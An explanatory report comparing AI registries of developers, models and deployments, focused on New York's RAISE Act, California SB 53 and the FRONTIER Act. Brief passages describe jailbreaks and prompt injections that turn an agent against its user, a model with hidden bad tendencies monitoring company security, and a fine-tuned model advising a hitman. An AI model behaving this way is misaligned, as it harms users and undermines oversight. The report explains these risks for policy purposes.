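# AI registries: whether to register developers, models or deployments

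## What an AI registry is and what its entries can stand for

An AI registry is an official list of companies, AI models or AI systems in use. The law requires someone to register each one and provide specified facts about it. Governments register many other things too. In the United States, states register companies and cars, and federal agencies register pesticides, medical devices and public offerings of securities. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, organisation, piece of property or type of good be known to a government agency before it can lawfully take part in the life of a jurisdiction.

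Officials use a register to find out what exists. Hadfield, a co-author of *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), calls this "legibility", a term from the political scientist James Scott, who applied it to the land maps and legal surnames that early states used to work out whom to tax. A register also identifies who can be held responsible. *AI Model Registries* explains that a company must, when it registers, name an agent who will accept service of process, the delivery of papers that starts a lawsuit. An unpaid supplier can then sue without first tracking down the shareholders.

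AI registries are recent and few, and their entries stand for different things. New York City's, begun in 2019, lists algorithmic tools that the city's own agencies used in making decisions. New York State opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where the largest developers must register, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. The EU has legislated for a database of high-risk systems, and a 2023 proposal for a US national registry would have listed advanced models.

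### Registration, licences and reports

A registering authority records facts, whereas a licensing authority decides beforehand who may do something, such as practise medicine or manufacture drugs, and can later withdraw that permission. McKernon and colleagues exclude licensing from their proposed registry, along with mandatory standards, meaning rules on how a company must carry on its business. Developers would report what they already know about a model but would not have to pass a test, because nobody yet knew well enough what the test should be.

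Toner and Fist had reached much the same view after workshops held in 2023 by two research centres, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. Licensing the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would have required settled risk-management practice and expert regulators, both of which workshop participants found lacking. A registry could start without either. This argument for starting with a registry weakens as testing matures. According to both works, a registry might later support stricter rules.

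Licensing can keep a model off the market, which registration alone does not do, and events in Washington in 2026 illustrate the difference. In June, a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 30 days to preview new models. NOTUS reported that the order also included a line saying that nothing in that section authorised mandatory government licensing. The same month, the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, described the result as an emerging system of de facto licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, used the same label in October, when the government had still not published its framework and outsiders could not tell which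 models it covered.

The line between registration and licensing can blur, though. Hadfield wants to penalise commercial buyers who don't check that a model has a valid registration, and points out that suspending the registration would then work as an off-switch. A register with that power has much of the force of a licence, even if registration requires no test.

Transparency reports and incident reports also differ from a register. A developer writes a transparency report for the public, usually when it releases a model, and sends an incident report to the authorities when something has gone wrong. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires both kinds of report as well as a register. A developer must publish a report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, stating among other things the release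 date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone, within 72 hours of establishing that the incident happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.

These duties do not all apply to the same companies. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* guide, the basic report and the incident notice are required of frontier developers generally, but registration is required only of those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A smaller firm that trains a frontier model must therefore publish a report and notify the state of incidents, but it does not appear on the register.

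A registry does not have to be public. Hadfield would let only the government see the model registry, much as tax authorities keep commercial details confidential. Toner and Fist would let the regulator decide what to publish.

### From developer to agent

AI reaches the public through a chain of things, and a government could register any of them. The choice of what to register is clearer for a car, which is one object with one identification number.

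The developer is the company that trains a model. Hadfield describes a model as a large neural network that takes an input converted into numbers, performs a vast number of operations on it and produces an output such as text. A model is identified by its weights, the numbers set during training. Strictly speaking, a developer that changes the weights has made another model, so developers speak of versions and group related versions into families. McKernon and colleagues count eight models in the GPT-3 family when OpenAI first published it, and at least fifty by 2024.

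Few people use a model directly. The developer builds it into a product, such as a chatbot, or sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. If a bank uses that access to sort loan applications, its system is a deployment, meaning a particular system that an identifiable operator uses for a particular purpose. Somewhat confusingly, New York's statute uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to third parties. This report calls that a release, and one release can lead to thousands of deployments.

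Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so a full entry for one deployment might have to name models from more than one developer.

A registry entry can also stand for an AI agent, a system that takes a fairly general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as email or computer code. Hadfield uses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who proposed testing a system by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Such an agent might hire people, set prices and sign supply contracts. If it failed to pay, the supplier would want to know whom to sue, and the name of the model would not help much, since thousands of users may have sent out agents that run on the same weights. Hadfield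 therefore proposes a separate register for agents, with a public and traceable identity for each. Depending on the liability rules a legislature chose, the entry would lead to a responsible person or business, or the law would treat the registered agent itself as a legal person that others could sue.

### Four choices that debate runs together

Anyone drafting a register has to choose a trigger, a registrant, a unit of record and a set of facts. The trigger is the condition that makes registration mandatory. The registrant is the person or company that must make the entry and answer for its accuracy. The unit of record is what a single entry stands for, and the facts are what the registrant must write in it. For a car, roughly, the trigger is use on public roads, the registrant is the owner, the unit is the vehicle, and the facts include the owner's name and address.

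The differences between what triggers registration, who files, what the entry stands for and which facts it must contain are easier to see in AI law. New York's trigger combines a model's training compute, which must exceed 10^26 arithmetic operations, with a company's revenue. The company then files, and the entry stands for the company. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists the required facts, which are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A legislature could keep the same trigger but require one entry per model.

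Once these choices are separated, some well-known arguments turn out to support a weaker or different conclusion. Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier regulation to cover large developers, but much of their case is about the weakness of compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that year. Toner and Fist add that a compute threshold that triggers strict duties would tempt developers to use creative accounting to stay under it, much as people split bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

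All of this counts against training compute as a trigger, but not against registering models. A law could cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, the trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch, and then require each company to list its models individually. Their other question, what counts as a new model, does affect the choice of what to register, because a list of models needs a rule for where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognize that a law's trigger can differ from what it regulates, and they discuss a hybrid in which a single model above 10^26 operations brings all of its developer's risky activities under the statute.

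### An invented firm and its entries

Suppose a firm called Alder has trained two model families, a large one with three versions and a small one with two. It runs three products of its own: a chatbot, a coding assistant and a transcription service. Another 400 businesses use its models through an API, and each runs one system built on one version. Alder now retrains one of the large versions and releases the result as a new version in the same family. The chatbot and 250 of the business customers switch to it, and Alder withdraws the old version.

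| One entry stands for | Entries before the update | Entries after | What someone has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| A model family | 2 | 2 | Add the new version under its family |
| A model version | 5 | 6 | Make a new entry and mark the old version as withdrawn |
| A deployment | 403 | 403 | Correct the version in 251 entries, if entries name one |

A register of individual agents would be even longer. If each of the 400 customers kept 50 agents running, it would hold 20,000 entries for those customers alone.

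The figure of 403 depends on assumptions. With two systems per customer, it becomes 803. If the law required registration only for sensitive uses such as credit and hiring, and 40 of the customers had one such use, the list would shrink to 40 entries. The unit of record would stay the same, but fewer deployments would trigger registration.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to how many parties have to file. Only Alder would file in a developer register or a model register. A deployment register that made operators responsible for filing would have 401 registrants, Alder and its 400 customers. The law could instead make Alder file for everybody, but then Alder would have to find out what its customers do with its models.

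For the family register, the work behind the update depends on how far the new version goes beyond the old ones. Under the scheme of McKernon and colleagues, Alder would simply report the new version's name unless it exceeded the most capable versions in the family by some margin, for which they suggest 20 per cent, on measures such as model size, training compute or amount of training data. Above the margin, Alder would owe a complete submission. (They also ask for fresh paperwork after a few years, whatever the size of the change.)

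The deployment register is harder to keep up to date, because 250 of the 251 outdated entries belong to customers. Alder may have switched them to the new weights automatically, and some may not know. A legislature could avoid the problem by recording only the operator and the purpose. But if the new version proved faulty, officials could not use the register to find out who was running it.

Other events don't change the model lists. Suppose a bank that already uses Alder's model to draft letters starts a second system that ranks loan applicants. The deployment register gains a 404th entry, but the entries for Alder and its models stay the same. If a larger company buys Alder, the developer's entry needs correcting at once, although the weights and the bank's loan system haven't changed.

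### Three positions, and proposals that mix them

Supporters of developer registration want the state to list companies because they think the risks of frontier AI come from everything a company does, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff. Supporters of model registration want an entry for each advanced model, with facts about how the developer built and tested it, because they argue that officials cannot regulate technology they don't know about. Supporters of deployment registration want the list to cover uses of AI on other people, recording which system is used, what it does and who operates it.

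Most proposals organise the registry around one unit, whether developer, model or deployment, and include some facts about the others. McKernon and colleagues recommend that a model's entry include the developer's legal name, business registration number and emergency contact, as well as a description of what the model does. New York's company filing must be renewed when a frontier model changes owner. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set duties by the size of the developer but also call for model cards, which are documents that describe individual models, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). New York City's list at first covered the agency, the tool and its purpose, and later added the type of model and details of its training data.

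## The case for registering developers

In July 2025, when American legislators were mostly choosing between rules for AI models and rules for the uses of AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that the law apply instead to the few large companies that develop the most powerful systems, and to everything risky those companies do. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of California's frontier law, lists Ball as an adviser and gives Ball's current employer as OpenAI, a company that New York expects to register.

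### Risks that no model entry would show

Even a very full description of a model would omit some of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. Suppose a developer discovers a much better way of training AI but guards the secret badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. The developer's existing models would be unchanged. The same is true if a company vets new staff carelessly and hires someone who sabotages its safety-critical systems, or if it quietly abolishes an internal check meant to prevent such sabotage. A legislature could try to describe the dangerous algorithms and regulate them directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the description itself might give secrets away.

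Models can also be dangerous in combination. Developers now build systems in which many small models work in parallel, each on part of a larger task. Each model might fall below a threshold for training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that a hundred of them together are safer than one large model. Two models in the same company can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a highly capable autonomous agent has no dangerous biological data, but a much weaker model does.

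A developer could use a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The damage this could do would depend on the model, but also on the company's trading strategies, its staff and any other software it had connected to the model.

These examples are hypothetical, and some support registering companies better than others. A model register could cover the biology example if it listed both models and an official read the two entries together. It would have more trouble covering the stolen secret and the careless hiring, because neither naturally belongs in an entry about a model. A register of deployments would record the trading system if the law covered a company's use of its own models.

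### Banks and drugs

American law regulates some industries, such as pharmaceuticals, mainly through the product, and others, such as banking, mainly through the company. Developing a medicine takes years, the process changes little from year to year, and a pill that has left the factory can't normally become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. Many of the rules for a bank depend on the bank itself, for instance on its size. Banks provide services continuously, and a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

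Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users faces constantly changing attacks, so its safety in any given week depends on how well the company is monitoring for them. These attacks include jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to ignore its safeguards, and prompt injections, in which text planted on a web page tricks an AI agent into working against its own user. Faults can also spread. If a developer uses a model with hidden bad tendencies to build newer models or monitor the company's security, the problem may affect all of those systems.

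The comparison works well for models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can change the safeguards at any time. It works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. The developer cannot monitor most of the copies or recall them, and in that respect an open-weight model is closer to the pill. Ball and Ramakrishnan also acknowledge that finance has both kinds of rule, since consumer protection law regulates certain financial products directly.

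### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Their sample statute would cover any individual or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend more than that in the current year. The term roughly means developing models that are trained on large and varied data and intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human or better. The wording is illustrative, and a legislature could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the two tests.

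They expect a spending trigger to last. By their estimate, five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and the firms and their budgets change far more slowly than the models do. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. Legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than developments like that. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the largest developers.

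A law could in principle apply to any model that showed a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving people, instead of relying on proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers would then have a reason not to look for such tendencies or disclose them. The public relies heavily on developers for this information, so losing it would outweigh the benefit of targeting dangerous models directly. A law triggered by a company's spending gives the company no reason to avoid testing its models.

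Registering developers according to their spending has measurement problems of its own. A large technology company does many kinds of research, and someone must decide which salaries and data centres count. Finding out what a company plans to spend means looking at its budget. Still, accountants and tax authorities deal with questions like these every year.

### From regulating companies to listing them

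This argument is about regulation in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss disclosure duties, risk protocols, independent auditors and even supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants, but they don't propose a register.

Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning still applies to a register of developers. If the law puts duties on a small group of companies, officials need to know who those companies are, who owns them and whom to call. Listing companies also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep that question out of disclosures too. They would have each company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running, and report separately on any major decision it made between those reports.

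The argument about risk applies less easily to registration. A simple register of company names and addresses mainly gives the state someone to contact with questions, and doesn't show how well a company guards its secrets. To address that risk, entries would have to include facts about security, hiring and internal oversight, or the law would have to impose separate duties on the companies listed.

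Officials may not learn much from a register of developers. With only five to ten firms to list, most of them famous, a civil servant could write the list in an afternoon. The register would be more useful for facts that are harder to find, such as who owns a private company, and for identifying any developer that nobody had noticed. If the register is public, journalists or rivals can also see when a company has not registered because it believes it falls just short of the threshold, and can ask why it is missing.

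### New York's section 1428

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, part of the RAISE Act, creates a register close to this simple kind. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, release or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the running costs. The duty applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, wherever they are headquartered. A business that only buys AI services doesn't have to register. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the act its present form, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

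The statement, according to the text that Public.Law reproduces, must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York State
- its owners, above a certain size of stake
- the names and details of a first, second and third contact, who deal with inquiries from the government

The ownership rules are the most detailed. If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of the developer, or did so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is the person who benefits from the shares, even if they are held in someone else's name. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 per cent. Few large listed companies have an owner with a stake that large, so this part of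 their statements may often be empty.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the reported facts change materially or if ownership of "the frontier model" passes to someone else. The last condition is odd because the listed items don't include the names of models. The register would show that OpenAI had filed, but not how many frontier models it had trained, or which ones. If a developer sold a model, it would have to renew a statement that had never named that model. The state could require these details without a new law, since section 1428 allows the office in charge to prescribe the form and require further information.

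The same act does create a record for each new frontier model, but the record is a transparency report that the developer publishes on its own website. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The list of required contents doesn't include the model's name here either.

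New Yorkers will have an official list of companies, but the reports on those companies' models will be scattered across their websites. Anyone who wants a list of models will have to compile it by hand from those sites. That list will omit models that developers have trained but not released, and it may lack some details because developers can redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security.

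The act also has rules outside the register that address company-wide risks. Every large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it governs itself internally and how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot lawfully drop a published safeguard without disclosing it. These rules partly address Ball and Ramakrishnan's worries about sabotage and the loss of internal checks. They leave a gap on theft, because the framework must cover model weights but not algorithmic secrets, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's first example was a stolen training method.

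The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The section leaves unclear whether the public will also see who owns each developer.

A company that fails to file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the costs. Over a full year the daily penalty comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue a company must exceed before it has to register. The penalty is also loosely drafted, because it applies to anyone who develops, releases or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act doesn't define, although it does define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

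Other parts of the act set much larger penalties. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if, for example, it fails to report an incident or follow its own framework. The National Law Review treats these penalties as separate from the daily penalty. But they also apply when a large developer fails to transmit a document the act requires, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. If a court agreed, staying off the register would become much more expensive.

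### The portal and its costs

The portal that opened on 10 November 2026 belongs to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises banks and insurers, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison. The National Law Review's guide, which doesn't mention a list of models, describes the filing in three steps: a large developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person using it has authority to act for the company, and submits the disclosure information.

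DIGIT is small so far. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September, and said that more would follow within months. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reported that Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security and compliance company, and that the state's budget for carrying out the act was $10.4 million. Infobae reported that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review the companies' safety frameworks.

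Large developers will pay the cost of administering the act in "pro rata shares", though section 1428 does not specify what the shares are in proportion to. If the state recovered the whole $10.4 million in one year from ten companies in equal parts, each would pay about $1 million; five would each pay about $2 million. The real bills may differ, since part of the budget is for building computer systems. Even so, the fee could easily exceed a year of daily penalties. The penalty clause adds the unpaid share because a company might otherwise save money by not registering.

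It is still unclear how the state will pursue a company that does not register. The Paypers reported that a spokesperson declined to give details when the portal opened. A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law.

The federal government has been trying to curb state AI laws for a year. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed these efforts at the end of November and mentioned no suit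 against New York's act.

### California, Illinois and Congress

New York borrowed most of the RAISE Act from California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and reports on new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But SB 53 has no counterpart to section 1428, and California keeps no list of the companies SB 53 covers. State officials hear from a developer when it sends them a required report, and the public can look for frameworks on company websites. Ziosi and colleagues count which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing the law. A register would show which companies had accepted that the law applied to them, though it would not settle which ones should be covered.

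Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes the law's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits, and does not mention a register.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, provides for registration. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would receive incident reports and registrations and license independent auditors. PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*, puts the duty to register on firms, which suggests a list of developers like New York's.

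| Law | List of developers | How it differs from the others | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, and the state must publish it | Incident reports within 72 hours | Portal open; law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | No | Incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None mentioned by The Paypers | Independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
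| FRONTIER Act | Registration with an Under Secretary of Commerce | Federal licences for the auditors | Not passed |

The federal bill has also moved towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. The sponsors' first draft, in June, applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The July text defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts or tax returns (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This makes it harder for a company to avoid coverage through its accounting choices. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin praised the bill for linking coverage to substantial investment in AI research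 and development.

A federal law might override New York's register. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It is debatable whether a list of companies and their owners falls under any of these. In November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would leave in place state laws that are more protective. At the end of that month, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not appeared. If the House doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

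### A capable company with little revenue

A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and sell almost nothing. Its low revenue would keep it off New York's register, and if it did not release the model, it would not have to publish a report on the model either. The register would omit a company that officials might particularly want to know about.

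The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have treated this laboratory as a large developer. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the act Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Hochul signed on the condition that the legislature would pass agreed amendments (Davis Polk, *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*). She objected that the bill put broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

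The change made things simpler for companies that operate in both states, and revenue is easy to check. But the danger Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind comes from what a company builds, which revenue doesn't measure. Their own trigger would cover the imaginary laboratory in any year it spent more than $1 billion on covered research.

Supporters of New York's test can answer that the $500 million includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a parent with it, so a small laboratory inside a rich group has to register. They can add that the law leaves out small firms on purpose, to spare them paperwork and keep officials' attention on the biggest developers. Those are good reasons to excuse a start-up from writing a long safety framework, but weaker reasons to excuse it from filing a form with its name, owners and telephone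 numbers. A legislature could set a lower threshold for registration than for the heavier duties and waive the fee for small firms. New York has done nearly the opposite, since its reporting duties apply to some companies that are too small to have to register.

A company might also try to stay under the threshold by spreading its research spending over several subsidiaries so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. In some circumstances a court can hold owners responsible for their company's debts, labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and banking rules take account of who controls a firm. Besides, so few companies work at the frontier that such an attempt would be obvious. New York's affiliate rule similarly treats linked companies together when measuring revenue.

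Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer for companies that are well behind the frontier but still dangerous. If the ability to help with a biological weapon, for example, spread to models that many firms could afford to build, a law covering a handful of large developers would miss most of those firms. They maintain that the leading developers would still pose distinct risks and need their own rules. For the other firms, they consider a second company-based scheme, if the number of firms stayed manageable. They also consider restricting the use and possession of powerful models, but fear this would threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about spending heavily to defend critical infrastructure.

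### When a developer changes hands

Companies change too, though more slowly than models. xAI, which develops the Grok models, became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. If section 1428 had been in force, xAI would have needed a new disclosure statement, because the statement must list its owners. This would have applied whether or not SpaceX also became the owner of the models, which is less clear because a company can change owners and keep its weights. SpaceX's revenue would have counted towards the $500 million threshold from then on.

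The ownership rules would have been harder to apply in a case like this if the buyer had been publicly traded. When a closely held subsidiary has a publicly traded ultimate parent, both of the statute's rules seem to apply. One requires the developer to list everyone with 5 per cent, and the other only an owner with at least half. DIGIT will have to choose between them, on its form or in a regulation.

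Otherwise, a developer register works well for a sale of this kind. Only one entry has to be corrected to show the new owner, whereas in a register of models someone would have to correct the entry for every Grok model. New York's five-year list of past owners also helps officials follow a private company through a series of sales.

A register of developers helps much less when a developer sells a model and stays in business. Suppose a registered company sells the weights of an older frontier model to a firm that has never trained one. The seller must renew its statement, but the statement doesn't list the model. The buyer may not have to register at all, because the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, and on a plain reading buying one isn't enough. The model would still be in use, but nobody could use the register to find the firm running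 it. A supporter could reply that such sales are likely to be rare and that DIGIT can ask the seller about the buyer. DIGIT can do so as long as it learns which model was sold.

### Training compute in the definition

New York's register covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The case against compute thresholds therefore applies to this register too. A developer could earn billions from very capable models that were each trained with fewer operations, and section 1428 would not apply to it.

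Registering companies makes disputes about the threshold less frequent. A model's compute total includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, and there are many ways to disagree about how to count it. But a company needs only one model above the threshold to qualify as a frontier developer, and the definition has no expiry date, so the compute of its other models no longer affects its status. In a model register, the same dispute could arise with every new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a hybrid law of this kind a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the faults of a compute threshold.

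The threshold can also come to cover companies far behind the leaders, because more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. Federal officials could drop companies that were no longer at the frontier, but if better methods made dangerous models possible with less training, they would have to wait for Congress to lower the thresholds. In New York, DIGIT can recommend changes to the state's act in an annual report that begins in 2028.

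Ball and Ramakrishnan's preferred trigger would not depend on training compute. It would cover a company whose best models needed little training if the company spent more than $1 billion a year on the research behind them. It would not cover a firm that built an equally capable model cheaply, perhaps by copying methods that others had paid to discover. New York's trigger would not cover that firm either if the model stayed under 10^26 operations.

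## The case for registering models

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments keep a national register with an entry for each of the largest AI models. They complained that officials knew only what the companies chose to tell them, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building. Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

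Under one proposal, the developer of any model slightly more capable than GPT-4 would confidentially register its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The developer would keep the weights and data files. Using an unregistered model would be illegal. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register, and existing export control laws might allow it to start without new legislation.

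The following year, McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and their co-authors developed the idea into a full design, in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. Hadfield's 2026 paper provides most of the theory. The case for registering models therefore comes largely from one group of collaborators.

### Why officials would need to know about models

Hadfield argues that until late 2022 the state could follow AI well enough without a register. Companies mostly trained each system for one purpose, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones or predicting who would repay a loan. Regulators already knew the hospital or bank that used it. General-purpose models changed this, because nobody can list in advance what people will do with them. A regulator who waits for each use to appear in a familiar industry will learn about the model late and bit by bit.

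Hadfield compares these models with electricity. Governments regulate the supply as well as the appliances, since all the appliances depend on it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares them with a jet engine, which may be dangerous before anyone knows which civilian or military aircraft it will power.

A second difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do. When an aircraft's autopilot fails, engineers can trace the fault to code that a person wrote. But a computer sets a model's weights during training, and researchers cannot yet explain much of what the weights do. In one experiment that Hadfield cites, researchers trained a model further on examples of insecure code. The model learned to write such code, but it also began advising people who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. An official who knew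 only the purpose of the extra training would have been unlikely to predict that advice.

Secrecy adds to the problem. Developers of frontier models usually don't disclose their methods or data, whereas a regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, or read the patent on a machine. Universities can't afford to build a copy of a frontier model to experiment on, and even companies that publish a model's weights often hide how they trained it.

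Officials can't defer to the experts on how dangerous AI is, because the experts disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton think AI threatens humanity's existence, and LeCun thinks the idea is ridiculous. Hadfield argues that a government can collect facts without first picking a side. The threshold for registration would therefore mark where the government lacks knowledge, without implying that models above it are dangerous.

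This shows that officials need information about models, but it is less clear that they need a standing register. An official with New York's list of companies could call the contacts and ask. A supporter of a register would reply that officials have to know a model exists before they can ask about it, and that answers in a common form are easier to compare. Hadfield imagines one developer disclosing a dangerous capability that the others have not yet tested for. If officials had an entry for every advanced model, they would know which developers to call next.

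Governments also know more than they did in 2023, because frontier developers in California must now publish a report with each new model, and those in New York will soon have to. But New York doesn't require the report to include the model's size, training compute or training data. The US federal government tried to collect some of this information. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, though McKernon and colleagues noted in September 2024 that no model yet qualified. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

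### Facts first, rules later

McKernon and colleagues propose a register that would help officials follow the technology, enforce existing rules and write better ones. It would also train civil servants to understand AI. None of these aims requires a compulsory test, and a weak compulsory test might do harm, because the public could take a pass as proof of safety, which the report calls "safety-washing". Developers would instead submit the results of whatever tests they had run and check their entries twice a year. Standard tests would become compulsory only once good ones existed.

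One drawback is that a developer can report less by testing less. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about laws that discourage companies from looking for dangerous tendencies, and their concern applies here in a milder form. A company would not lose its registration over a bad result, but the result could still attract unwelcome attention. Hadfield expects the opposite effect, because a company that must describe its models to the government will have to keep good internal records of the models it is building and what it knows about them.

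Developers may also doubt that the register would stay so light. McKernon and colleagues deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licences, compulsory off-switches and limits on who may use the most powerful models among the measures it could later support. The 2023 proposal also describes registration as a first step towards licensing where policymakers see a need, for instance for models that help manage the power grid. A legislature would still have to pass each measure, and it would have better evidence when it did. But a company that opposes licensing has a reason to oppose the register.

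### Eleven groups of facts

McKernon and colleagues would require registration of a model that met any one of four conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text and other data
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters when it runs, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers in the network
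- its training took at least 10^23 operations and it specialises in, or has shown it can help with, a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks

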